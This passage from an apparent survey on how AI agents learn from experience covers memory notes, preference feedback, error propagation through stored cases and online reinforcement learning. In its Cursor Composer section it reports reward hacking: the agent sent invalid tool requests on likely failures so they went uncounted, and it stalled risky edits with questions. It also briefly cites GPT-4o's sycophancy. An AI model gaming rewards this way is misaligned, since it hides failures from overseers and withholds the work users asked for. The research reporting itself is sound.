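The preference changes were also unusually sharp. Every household user reversed the beliefs behind their preferences at once, switching, for example, from high shelves for hygiene to low shelves for convenience. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 histories of how real users engaged with particular categories of content. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same category, and in 8%, a new interest grew. Ana's break with Harlow may therefore be less typical than a slow change in what she orders.

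*WASP* (2026) offers some evidence of such gradual change. It compared product reviews or research abstracts written by the same person at different times, and found that those written further apart were less similar. A person's most recent writing was the best guide to what they wrote next. In one of the two datasets, their oldest writing was hardly more useful than a stranger's. People's topics may have changed along with their tastes, so this is only indirect evidence of preference drift.

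### Feedback on what to remember

In October, Ana's requests agent had no record of why she left Harlow. Suppose she replies, "Always keep a record of why I drop a supplier." PAHF could save this as another note about her. *AdaMem* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses this kind of feedback to change the rule for writing notes.

AdaMem keeps a short written policy for each person or situation the agent deals with, such as "From Ana, keep changes of supplier and the reasons for them." The language model receives this policy along with each conversation that the system turns into memories. A model periodically revises the policy based on recent questions and corrections, while the model weights stay frozen.

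Chen and colleagues built AdaMem on top of Mem0 and compared it with Mem0 alone, so the two systems differed mainly in the policy. They generated five stories, each covering ten weeks of conversations with six people. Each person wanted the agent to remember different things, such as a manager's final decisions or an engineer's conclusions and key figures. Every week the agent answered ten questions and received feedback, and AdaMem then updated its policies.

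The researchers tried two kinds of feedback. Both gave the agent the right answer after a mistake, but only one also stated what the person wanted the agent to remember. Chen and colleagues call the kind without that statement "implicit", although a correction is explicit feedback in the sense used above.

AdaMem raised accuracy from 80.0% to 84.35% and stored 9.27% fewer memories, averaged over two language models and both kinds of feedback. Accuracy rose by 9.0 and 4.4 points for the two models when users stated their preferences, and by 1.8 and 2.2 points when the agent had to infer them. In one audit of substantive policy changes made without stated preferences, 46.1% moved the policy further from what the user wanted and 37.1% moved it closer.

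Even a good policy did not stop the model from saving irrelevant details. When people stated their preferences, the policies in that audit were 95% in line with their wishes by the tenth week. But the model left out only 20.1% of the irrelevant details it was supposed to omit, compared with 10.9% for Mem0. It saved 93.6% of the facts people wanted it to keep. A rule telling the agent to ignore Ana's small talk would probably not keep most of it out of memory.

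The improvement may also be smaller than 9 points. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same condition on 20 new stories, the gain fell to 1.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.35 to 3.25) that includes zero. This larger test is the better estimate of what AdaMem adds. On the original five stories, a model that could read every conversation in full scored about 97%, which suggests that both memory systems were still losing a lot of relevant information.

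### Benchmarks for preferences that develop

Users don't express most of their preferences in one clear statement. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around preferences that appear during ordinary tasks and become more detailed later. A user might first ask for help finding a conference, then reject the largest one because it is too crowded. The benchmark covers ten simulated users, about 800 events and more than 2,000 preference details.

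PERMA gives the agent tasks before the relevant preferences appear, immediately after the last relevant conversation, and at the end of the whole history. All the memory systems in the main comparison became less accurate between the second point and the third. Tasks that drew on preferences from several areas of life were harder than tasks that drew on one. MemOS, the most accurate memory system on the multiple-choice questions, satisfied the simulated user on the first attempt in 54.8% of single-area tasks and 30.6% of multi-area tasks.

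One round of feedback helped a great deal. On single-area tasks, MemOS satisfied the user within two attempts 80.1% of the time. Some of PERMA's creators work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so MemOS's lead over rival systems needs independent confirmation. The decline over time is easier to trust because it affected MemOS too.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of preference, about how a person wants the agent to behave. Ana might let it reorder paper on its own but want to approve any message to her family. The benchmark, MemPABench, follows four simulated users through 99 sessions over four months. The researchers based these users on television characters and changed their names so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge of the programmes.

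The users had 14 kinds of preference, with separate settings for work and personal life. They never stated their settings, so the agent had to learn them from the users' reactions. Five times in each history, an action by the agent had a bad result and the user changed one setting. For example, if the agent sent a message too early, the user might demand confirmation in future.

Three systems that retrieve stored memories did no better than an agent with no memory. An agent that kept its notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but it also applied preferences outside the settings where they belonged. Even after finding the right preference, the models sometimes reverted to their default behaviour. These results are much less encouraging than PAHF's. The indirect feedback probably explains part of the difference, since PAHF's users stated explicitly what they wanted.

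### Studies with real people

Gröner and Chiou ran a similar experiment with simulated users and then with people. GPT-4o wrote summaries, the user edited them, and the system tried to learn from the edits. One method showed the model the user's five latest edits, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, both methods needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing.

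In an experiment with 30 people, Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method helped. Scores improved over time for the group with the running list, but its members mostly deleted sentences, and some seemed tired. Simulated users rewrote summaries more heavily and more consistently, which made their preferences easier to infer. The groups had only 8 to 13 people and the learning methods were simplified, so the experiment does not rule out learning from edits, but it gives a reason to doubt large gains measured only with simulated users.

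Other studies found people benefited. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 participants an agent that reviewed each session and saved what it had learned about how they liked to work. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. However, participants had adopted these preferences for the study and made sure the agents followed them. People may be less consistent about their own preferences and less willing to keep repeating them.

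In the same work's simulations, users made progress only when the agent followed their preferences. Even so, memory raised the largest model's success rate only from 41.78% to 46.38%. The number of times a user had to restate a preference fell more sharply, from 2.98 to 1.96 per session. In the study with people, participants found personalisation less effective when they moved between coding, writing and mathematics, which is similar to the difficulty with multi-area tasks in PERMA.

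In *PersonaMail* (2026), people writing emails with the assistant took about as long as with a Gemini baseline on first use, because they had to explain what they wanted. When they used it again, they averaged 8 minutes 55 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 24 seconds for the baseline. One participant answered the assistant's questions carefully the first time, just checked the assistant's answers the second time, and trusted it more by the third. Less checking saves time, but it also makes a lack of corrections weaker evidence that the assistant is right.

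The advantage of personalisation can be modest when people judge the responses themselves. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 participants compared personalised and ordinary responses to everyday situations and chose the personalised one 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Most of these studies are too short to capture a change of mind like Ana's. She used Harlow for nearly five months before she left. Mehri and colleagues' sessions took about an hour and a half per participant. Hossain and colleagues collected conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks and asked them to label the preferences the system had extracted.

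## What does an agent gain, and what errors does it repeat, by reusing its past work?

The purchasing agent can know that Ana prefers Brightwell without knowing how to fill in Brightwell's order form. Suppose quantities of paper on the form are in cases of two boxes. An employee asks for ten boxes, the agent types 10, and twenty boxes arrive. The agent could make this mistake every month if it keeps nothing from its past work. Keeping a record of the order might help it get the next one right, but it might also look up the old order and copy the 10.

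### From a finished task to a lesson

An agent can save a finished task as a case or as a lesson. A case holds the request and what the agent did, and the model later reads it as an example. A lesson is a general statement drawn from the case, such as "When ordering paper from Brightwell, enter half the number of boxes."

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) traces how agents came to reuse their past work. Reflexion (2023) showed that an agent could improve within a single task by giving itself feedback in words. ExpeL (2023) drew reusable lessons from a separate training phase. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) turned successful attempts into workflows, which are sequences of steps for a type of task.

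ReasoningBank, a 2025 system by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, condenses both failed and successful attempts into lessons about strategy. It improved results on web and programming benchmarks. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, so the agent can learn without waiting for a person. But the judge can be wrong. In Ana's office, it might count the order as a success when Brightwell confirms it, days before the twenty boxes arrive.

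Tablan and colleagues test whether an agent that has solved a task will solve it again, and compare learning from a verdict alone with learning from a correction. According to them, earlier work of this kind measured success on single attempts and did neither.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company and tested its product, Spark, on the banking tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations. The agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and has to make the right changes to a database. It starts without the bank's rules and must look for them in about 700 documents. For all but one of the 97 tasks, a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct.

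Each agent went through the whole set of tasks four times. The control agent could search the documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next. The others started with an empty memory and received one of two kinds of feedback after each conversation:

- **Verdict:** the agent learned only whether it had succeeded.
- **Correction:** the agent learned whether it had succeeded and, if it had failed, also received the correct sequence of actions.

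The agent then wrote one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It could not save anything during the conversation, so mistakes it was confident about could not enter memory before the verdict arrived. After a failure with only a verdict, the agent could record what to avoid but could not propose a correct action, because it had no way to verify one. The purchasing agent would learn from a verdict that typing 10 was wrong, and from a correction that it should have typed 5.

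| Model | Feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 | Successes repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 | |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

For Mistral Large, corrections raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7) and verdicts by 3.9 points (0.8 to 7.2). Verdicts led to fewer solutions, but the agent repeated those solutions more reliably, perhaps because it had found them itself.

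The gains came over repeated attempts, as one would expect from memory. On the first attempt, the three Mistral agents solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, differences small enough to be due to chance. By the fourth attempt, the agent with verdicts solved 14 and the agent with corrections solved 23.

The agent still had 74 failures on the fourth attempt, even though it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. It may have written a poor rule, failed to find the rule, or not recognised that it applied. The wording of the rules probably matters. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's finished set of rules, compared with 23.7% on its fourth attempt with its own. But Sonnet had also solved more tasks, so it had more successes to write about.

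These lessons seem to have been narrow. By the end of the first round, the memory held rules from most of the other tasks, but first attempts went no better than they did without memory. A rule about Brightwell's cases of paper, for example, would not help with an order of toner from someone else. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. They did not test new types of task.

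The feedback was also always correct and immediate, whereas in an office it can be late, missing or wrong. Each condition ran only once, and all the tasks came from one field.

### Gains against the same agent without memory

A strong model can do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run every agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each task. Their benchmark, CL-Bench, reports the difference as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

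gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

In one of its six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The database has obscure column names and inconsistent formats, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned goes out of date.

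In November 2026, Anthropic published results on this task for its own models. Each question began in a new session, and the agent received the correct answer afterwards. All it could carry forward was a folder of notes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 on average without memory and 0.838 with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.644 to 0.833, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*. If the highest possible score is 1, Opus 5.5's gain is

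(0.838 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655) = 0.53

So memory produced about half of the possible improvement. If the agent had answered every question correctly, those scores would correspond to about five queries per question without memory and between two and three with it.

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of the research by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how the notes changed from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, guessing the cause, testing the guess and writing a rule. Most of its entries included both the rule and the evidence for it.

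Asawa and colleagues had found less benefit from separate memories with models from earlier in 2026. Across their six tasks, Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, with its entire history in the context window and no separate memory. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% this way and 20.2% with the memory software Mem0, but only 7.8% when it kept a notepad. Some agents kept an early wrong belief about a database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

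Keeping everything in the context window worked partly because each task had only tens of problems. A purchasing agent that places orders for years would run out of room.

### How much to tell the agent about its memory

Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while the newer Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read its files first and test its guesses explicitly, so the older model could evidently use a memory but needed to be told how.

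More specific instructions could also do harm. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved when Anthropic simply told them that a memory folder was available, but they lost most of that gain when it told them to record only failures. Under that instruction, the purchasing agent would record that typing 10 was wrong but not that typing 5 had worked.

The Pokémon comparison mentioned earlier, between an agent with 413 memory files and one with about ten, shows another way notes can go wrong. The older agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote a separate file for every battle, item it picked up and character it met. These files went out of date as the game progressed, and the agent spent more and more of its time managing them. After about 10,000 steps, it began a fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no progress in the game.

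At about that stage, Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge, the game's measure of progress, and Claude Fable 5 had won four. 机器之心 counts nine files for Fable 5 plus a top-level summary file, which is probably why Lorica gives the number as 10. The summary file held the agent's current goal, plans for coming battles and rules for using its own memory. Other files held routes and tactics. For example, Fable 5 failed seven times to catch a Magikarp, an easy target, then changed the timing of its button presses, caught it at once and wrote down the trick.

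Neither agent also played without memory, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the database task.

### Lessons that never reach the agent

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from their notes when the same kind of problem comes back in a new form. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Over 200 rounds, 25 puzzles kept returning with new grids, often after long gaps. The agent was penalised for requesting a worked example or submitting a wrong answer. If it remembered a puzzle's rule, it could solve the puzzle again without a penalty.

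The main measure was how much of this cost an agent saved compared with the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, an agent that kept its own notes saved 25% on new versions of familiar puzzles. A much simpler program, which stored the worked examples and showed them again automatically, saved 44% compared with the same program without memory. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the agent's own notes produced no measurable saving.

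The GLM agent had written down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness, prime-agent, showed it the right rule only 40 of the 154 times the agent returned to a puzzle. This is the retrieval failure described earlier.

Memory failed at other points when Lenton and colleagues used a different model, GPT-6 Luna. In prime-agent, a note lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global. The agent never marked any that way, although the instructions explained the rule. A second harness loaded its stored advice every time, but the advice was too general to help. A third never moved anything into its lasting memory.

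Simply asking the agents to save more helped only in some cases, but detailed guidance worked much better. Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a small program for each puzzle, test it on the examples, save it and run it when the puzzle returned. The GLM agent then saved 74%, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% in the three harnesses. Qwen still saved nothing measurable with this guidance alone.

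Even good notes helped only with puzzles the agent had already seen. None of the agents that relied on stored notes or programs improved measurably on 100 new puzzles, although many of these shared building blocks with the old ones. This is consistent with the banking experiment, where the lessons were also narrow. Training the model's weights did help with new puzzles, as the next section explains.

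Lenton works for Unify, which builds its own agent systems. The puzzles are also unlike most office work, and Lenton and colleagues leave open how well the same harnesses learn on other tasks.

### Copying past cases, including wrong ones

Retrieving a relevant record can make an agent worse if the record is wrong. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. If the purchasing agent retrieves last month's request for ten boxes, it will tend to produce last month's order, including the 10.

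The experiments covered three agents that used stored cases as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified types of attack on a computer network. Each began with 100 or 180 cases and then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. Most of the experiments used the small model GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers varied which new cases entered memory. These are the percentages of tasks each agent got right:

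| New cases stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. The strict check more than doubled accuracy on hospital records. It stands in for a careful human reviewer, but few businesses could afford to have one look at every task.

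The language model's approval was a less reliable filter. It nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records but left the driving agent below the version that stored nothing. ReasoningBank also depends on a language model's verdict, so its lessons are probably only as good as that judge is at the particular job. (It does have the advantage of keeping failures as lessons about what went wrong, whereas these agents treated every stored case as an example to follow.)

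Xiong and colleagues tested whether wrong cases were to blame by letting the driving agent retrieve the same cases with the stored outputs replaced by correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions then widened when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's approval, but gradually closed with the strict check. This is good evidence that the agent's errors were spreading from one task to the next through its memory, which the researchers call error propagation.

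The link between similar requests and similar outputs also appeared with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Today's models are much stronger and may detect incorrect examples more readily, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

### How errors build up

An agent can get worse even when its language model and its tasks stay the same. Suppose, in a simple example with invented numbers, that the agent retrieves one past record at random for each task and stores every output as a new record. It fails 10% of the time after retrieving a correct record and 80% of the time after retrieving a wrong one.

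Let *p* be the share of stored records that are wrong. Then

failure rate = 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

If every record is correct at the start, *p* is 0 and the agent fails on 10% of tasks. But those failures go into memory, where they cause more failures. The share of wrong records keeps rising until new records are wrong exactly as often as old ones:

*p* = 0.1 + 0.7*p*, so *p* = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3

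The agent ends up failing on a third of its tasks, more than three times its original rate. If a wrong record always led to a failure, the equation would become *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*, and almost every record in memory would eventually be wrong.

Now add a check that catches half of the wrong outputs before the agent stores them and never rejects a correct one. Write *f* for the failure rate. For each output the agent produces, it stores 0.5*f* wrong records and 1 − *f* correct ones on average, which makes 1 − 0.5*f* in total. The share of wrong records therefore settles where

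*p* = 0.5*f* / (1 − 0.5*f*), with *f* = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

Substituting for *f* gives 0.35*p*² − 0.6*p* + 0.05 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.088, so about 9% of stored records are wrong and the agent fails on about 16% of tasks.

The check catches only half of the wrong outputs, but it reduces the rise in the failure rate by nearly three-quarters, from 23 points to 6, because each wrong record it keeps out would have produced more wrong records later.

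The model oversimplifies by assuming random retrieval. A real agent retrieves the records most similar to its current task, so its errors can stay concentrated in one kind of work. The purchasing agent could get every paper order from Brightwell wrong while doing everything else well, and its overall failure rate would hardly show the problem.

### Deleting records

Checking records before storing them does not remove bad records already in memory. Xiong and colleagues tried two rules for deleting them. The first deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The second deletes records that the agent has retrieved at least a set number of times, if the tasks that used them went badly on average.

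They also combined the rules. Their formula for this deletes a record only if it meets both conditions, but the combined method left fewer records than either rule alone, which suggests that meeting one condition was enough. With the strict check in place, these were the percentages of tasks right, with the final number of records in brackets:

| Records deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
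|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Rarely used | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Removing rarely used records cut the memory by at least 60% and barely changed accuracy. Removing records with poor results improved accuracy for all three agents, even though the strict check had already kept out many wrong outputs.

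One reason is that a correct record can still be a bad example. Suppose Harlow's form counted single boxes. A record of ordering ten boxes from Harlow by typing 10 in the form would be accurate. It would also look very similar to a request for ten boxes from Brightwell, but typing 10 in Brightwell's form would bring twenty. Xiong and colleagues found that the records their second rule deleted often resembled the new task but led to quite different outputs, a problem they call misaligned experience replay.

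The second rule needs reliable judgements of how each task went. When a language model made those judgements, deleting records with poor results lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 34.0% for the driving agent and from 60.7% to 53.1% for the network agent. The model sometimes rated good work as bad, which led to the deletion of useful records. Agents can also recheck their notes against the original logs between sessions. Anthropic has tested this approach, which a later section covers.

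An agent that deletes records by results also has to fail several times before it removes a bad one. Deleting by use can remove good records of rare jobs. If Ana's office orders printed calendars every December, a rule that deletes anything unused for six months would remove the record of that job every summer.

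## When should feedback change the model itself?

The purchasing agent can store Ana's choice of supplier in a one-sentence note. A general habit is harder to store in a note, such as checking the units on any unfamiliar order form before typing a quantity. The agent would have to find the note and recognise that it applies to a form it has never seen. Training is meant to build the habit into the model's weights, so that the agent checks the units even if it doesn't find a note.

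### From a click to a new version

Training from live use is a loop:

1. The software logs what the agent did and how the user responded.
2. It converts the response into a reward, which is a number that scores the action, or into a corrected example that shows what the agent should have done.
3. A training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely, or to bring the model's output closer to the corrected example.
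4. The developer tests the new version.
5. If it passes, the developer releases it and starts logging again.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes responses, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the training program uses those scores as rewards to gradually adjust the first model's weights (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

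Live use can supply the scores directly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small change to Continue, a programming assistant that suggests code. The software logs a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key. It logs a rejection if the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass, so it can log a good suggestion as rejected when the user takes longer than that to read it.

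A rejection also doesn't show what the user wanted instead. Ana's reply "No, that form counts cases, so type 5" includes the correction, and a developer can train on it. OpenClaw-RL, a 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, uses replies like this to train personal agents during use. It gives the model a hint drawn from the user's reply, then trains the model to act the same way without the hint.

### Cursor's code suggestions

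Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published figures for a loop of this kind. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then

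expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns a reward of 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model earns the most reward if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further edits elsewhere in the code.

The training program uses a method called the policy gradient. In the notation used earlier, *w* stands for the weights:

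change in *w* ∝ average of (reward × ∇ log *P*(action))

*P*(action) is the probability the model gave to the action it took. The term ∇ log *P*(action) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

For example, suppose a toy model with a single weight *w* shows a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 50% when *w* is 0. The gradient of the log-probability there is 0.5. With a step size of 1, one acceptance moves *w* by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and raises the probability to 59%. One rejection moves *w* by −0.125 and lowers the probability to 47%. About three rejections cancel one acceptance, which matches the 25% threshold.

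The formula holds only for actions that the current model chose, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect fresh reactions to it. This took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

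### Training a whole agent every five hours

By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach on Composer, a programming agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at something else, and releases it if the results are good.

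Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. After training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error.

Composer also learned a way to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding any interaction that included an invalid tool request. Composer began to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad examples.

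The other problem came from rewarding the agent for the edits it made. Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Questions are often useful, as the PAHF experiments showed, but this reward did nothing to limit them. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they asked for, and each failed attempt reveals a problem to fix. This argument is reasonable for broken tool requests, but it is much weaker when users themselves reward the wrong thing, as they did before OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025 (covered in a later section).

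Ana's office could not run this loop by itself. Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress. An office that places a few dozen orders a month would wait a very long time for one batch.

### Adapters

Updating every weight is expensive. Many developers instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original model frozen. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix *W* in the model:

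*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 128, *B* is 4,096 by 128 and *A* is 128 by 4,096. Training changes only the numbers in *B* and *A*, which total about 1.05 million, or 6% as many as in *W*.

One server can hold a single copy of the model and many adapters. Ana's office could in principle have its own adapter, and switching it off would restore the original model exactly.

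### Does training help with new tasks?

The notes in Continual-ARC helped agents with puzzles they had already seen but did little for new ones. Lenton and colleagues also trained an adapter on the same stream of 200 puzzle rounds. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and the teacher was a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash.

The student played the puzzles. For each situation it reached, the teacher wrote the reply it would have given, and training moved the student towards that reply. The teacher could read expert playing rules that the student never saw. This method, called DAgger, has an advantage over copying a teacher's own games because the student also gets advice on situations that only its mistakes would lead to.

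After training, the student solved 49% of 100 new puzzles, compared with 19% before. It also spent 29% less on worked examples and wrong answers. On new instances of familiar puzzles, it spent 57% less.

Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the new puzzles in the prime-agent harness but 31 in a plain loop with no coding tools. In the harness, many of its replies contained no action the software could read. Training added about 18 points over the untrained score in the plain loop, compared with 30 over the untrained score in the harness.

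The teacher's playing rules also explain some of it. With those rules but no training, the student solved between 22 and 33 new puzzles each time it took the test, while the trained student solved between 47 and 52. The rules alone produced about a third of the trained student's saving. The rest seems to be skill at the puzzles, which the student had not gained from instructions or notes.

This is good evidence that training can generalise where notes do not, but it is not evidence about learning from users, because the student received 21,047 detailed replies from a better model. When Lenton and colleagues rewarded the student only for solving a puzzle, progress stalled after a few early wins. They also tried a method related to OpenClaw-RL, in which the student learned from its own behaviour after seeing the teacher's move. The student often mistook the teacher's move for one it had already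 made, and ended up worse than the untrained model.

Training for one user took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,250, which includes the teacher's replies but not running the student. The system trained after nearly every round, but 152 of the 177 training runs left the adapter unchanged because there was soon little more to learn from one user's puzzles.

The student showed no measurable catastrophic forgetting. Each training run used every earlier game, which probably protected the old skills. Reusing everything is easy with 200 puzzles but would be harder with several years of office work.

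### Learning to use notes

Training can also make an agent better at using its external memory. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could read, but not change, notes written by another agent. The notes and the harness stayed fixed. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost, and the test questions differed from the training tasks.

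Engram tried this on its own internal workspace, a simulated law firm with about 100 million tokens of documents, and the sales data of a simulated office-supplies business. Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes. The agent learned which notes to open and when to check them against the original documents.

These skills lasted when the notes changed. A model trained on the first version of its notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits. For Ana's office, this would mean someone could replace Harlow with Brightwell in the notes without retraining the agent that reads them.

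Engram sells this kind of technology, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation. Still, its cost figures, in contrast to those from Continual-ARC, show that training a model's weights is not always more expensive than writing notes. Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as building the notes, because a model had to read a vast collection of documents to write them.

### Weights and notes compared

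| | External memory | Trained weights or adapter |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task | Little or no help on Continual-ARC's new puzzles | 49% of those puzzles solved, up from 19% |
| Cost | Very little for one note, a lot for a company's whole archive; the model also has to read notes each time it uses them | About $1,250 for one user in Continual-ARC; less to read afterwards |
| Speed | The next session, or sooner | About two hours for Cursor's Tab and five for Composer |
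| Privacy between users | Separate stores keep people's information apart | A shared model learns from everyone; separate adapters have less data to learn from |
| Inspection | A person can read the note | A person can test what the model does, but cannot easily trace it to an experience |
| Reversal | Edit or delete one entry | Return to an earlier version and lose everything learned since |

The entry on generalisation needs a qualification. In three pooled runs by Lenton and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash with its own notes saved about 8% on new puzzles, but with different comparison runs the saving was too small to distinguish from zero.

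Keeping users' data separate protects privacy but can limit what a model learns. Training the student on one user's puzzles produced a saving of 29% on new puzzles, and training it on two users' puzzles produced 40%. Four users' puzzles did no better than two users' puzzles at first, but the saving rose to 46% when the researchers retrained the student on all the data at once. A developer who keeps a separate adapter for each office gives up some of this benefit, but training one model on every office's data risks passing Ana's supplier prices to a competitor. The puzzles contained no private information, so the experiment could not measure how often such leaks would happen.

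Changes to a model's weights can be reversed, but only crudely. Lenton and colleagues kept every adapter, so they could restore the student to its state after any round. But if the purchasing agent had learned a bad habit from its March orders, going back to February's adapter would remove both the habit and everything useful the agent had learned since.

### Will notes be enough?

Supporters of external memory can point to strong results from frozen models. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Moon (2026) describes AutoFyn, a system that starts each round in a fresh session and carries results forward only in files and reports. A verifier checks the work, and the system uses the verdict to update those files. On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, every model with room to improve scored higher in AutoFyn than in its vendor's programming agent. AutoFyn also used specialised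 agents to try many approaches, so memory may account for only part of the difference.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), agents used files to learn games whose rules the player has to discover. They tested guesses a few moves at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. They scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. But for each contest, one of the two systems' selected entries used weights that reinforcement learning had already improved on other attempts. That training had improved the general skill of playing, while the files held what the agents learned about a particular game.

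When Asawa and colleagues kept the whole history in the context window, their results also suggested that a good model needs little machinery to learn from recent experience. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes this argument furthest.

Others think the limits of notes will remain. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that an agent with a growing memory must either keep everything, which makes the store ever larger, or compress heavily and risk losing something critical. In Continual-ARC, the teacher's replies came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what fitted in the student's context window, but training could use all of them. Lenton and colleagues expect harnesses to become thinner over time and to serve mainly to train the model inside them.

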